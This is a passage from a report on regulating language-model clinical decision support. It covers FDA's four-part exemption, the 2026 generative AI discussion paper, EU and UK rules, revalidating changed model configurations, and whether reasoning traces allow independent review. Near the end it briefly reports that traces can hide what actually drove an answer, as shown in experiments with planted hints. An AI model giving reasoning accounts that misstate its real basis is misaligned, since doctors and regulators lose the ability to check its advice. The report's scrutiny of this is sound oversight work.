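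The last stage repeats for as long as the product is in use. Changing the model version, default effort, router or prompt creates a new configuration, so the hospital should rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the old and new answers with the same paired test. For every reply, the software should record the version, the mode and whether the answer was complete, because otherwise nobody can tell which configuration produced a mistake.

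Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to repeat such a test every night, in case a supplier changes the model without notice. This would catch a large change, such as the supplier switching off reasoning, but could easily miss a small one. If the old and new versions disagree on 20 of 200 cases, the test would detect a decline only if the old version were right in about 15 or more of those cases and the new version in 5 or fewer, which is a drop in accuracy of at least five percentage points.

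### The test for exempt software in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software for diagnosis can count as one. A device may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets are law, and software must meet all of them:

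1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
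4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes any product that reads scans, skin photographs or heart tracings, however well its output is explained. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can qualify. The third condition excludes software that gives advice meant for patients.

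Ranked lists of diagnoses meet the third condition, but a single specific diagnosis does not. Still, FDA says it will not enforce device rules against a product that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Its example is a differential diagnosis that narrows to one disease because the alternatives are highly improbable. For difficult cases, the exemption therefore favours a list. In the trial with radiologists, however, participants did better with a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis than with five ranked diagnoses, although differences in GPT-4's accuracy could explain that result.

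FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It treats an alert for sepsis or stroke as a device, for example. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials added that an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device. A model gains no exemption by answering quickly, because the condition concerns how much time the doctor has. A tool for complex outpatient cases is much more likely to qualify than one that advises during a cardiac arrest.

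### FDA's proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI includes language models. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy, so it left the January guidance in place. Comments closed on 19 October.

FDA's discussion paper supports validating the whole configuration. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates from their model suppliers, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

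Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes testing that would begin with benchmarks for safety, clinical skill and consistency, including whether a product settles on a diagnosis too early. Confirmation could then come from past cases, a silent run, actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, or a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, but not every product would need a prospective study.

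FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has campaigned for this and argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. That argument is reasonable for model version changes, which happen after approval. But monitoring works only if someone notices the error, and a doctor who accepts persuasive wrong advice has no reason to report it. Trials with planted errors remain the better test for that kind of failure.

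FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics says FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer over a fixed protocol.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law has no equivalent of the four-part American exemption. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating individual patients. Software that informs such decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. An independent body must then assess it before sale, even if doctors can review its reasoning. The European Commission proposed revisions to the regulation in December 2025, including to its rules on software, so these requirements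 may have changed.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices that require independent assessment. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, demonstrate accuracy and design for human oversight, which includes making the people who oversee the system aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

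In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software intended for diagnosis. The regulations derive from older European rules that place much decision support in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. The regulator, the MHRA, has planned to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. In England, a safety standard called DCB0160 also requires health organisations to assess the clinical risks of software when they deploy or modify it. A hospital could reasonably treat a new model version or router as a modification.

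### Can a reasoning trace count as independent review?

The American exemption depends on whether a doctor can review "the basis" of a recommendation, and a reasoning trace seems an obvious way to provide that. At the town hall, FDA officials said that software using a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review. The guidance allows alternatives to its own suggestions. According to the guidance, doctors also benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the particular patient, which a good trace can show.

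If "basis" means the medical grounds for the advice, a trace can supply them whether or not it is faithful, as when o3 cited a guideline as a reason not to give adenosine to the woman with asthma. Doctors explain their advice to colleagues in much the same way, without having to show how their brains produced it.

If "basis" means whatever determined the answer, a trace may not show it at all, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Even on the more generous reading, a trace can leave out the findings that count against the advice, but FDA says recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information.

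FDA also suggests providing much that a trace doesn't contain, including a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, the data behind it, the results of clinical studies and any missing information about the patient. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, another law firm's commentary, warns makers of products based on language models to consider whether the training data is accessible enough to make a doctor's review possible. Few hospitals could meet that standard with a commercial model whose training data is secret. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) goes further and advises companies to expect device oversight for "black-box large language models". These are lawyers' readings, not rulings, and Orrick's is in tension with the officials' later remark that such software may qualify.

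Length is another obstacle. FDA wants the information to present what matters most to the decision first and to avoid overload. A raw trace several pages long does neither, and summarizing it can introduce new errors.

A reasoning trace alone is unlikely to satisfy the fourth condition as FDA interprets it. A better candidate is a short argument, written so that a doctor can check it, that links each finding to its line in the record, states what is missing, gives the strongest evidence against the diagnosis and cites a dated guideline. The product would also need to supply validation results for the configuration in use. If the supplier changes the router or the effort limit, a doctor who relies on the old results is reviewing evidence about a different product.

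Developers can test whether doctors actually review the argument. FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition, but officials at the town hall had no specific recommendations for what the testing should involve. A good test would be a trial with planted errors. If doctors given the argument accept wrong advice as often as doctors given only the answer, the argument has not helped them to judge the advice independently, even if they say they found the argument clear.
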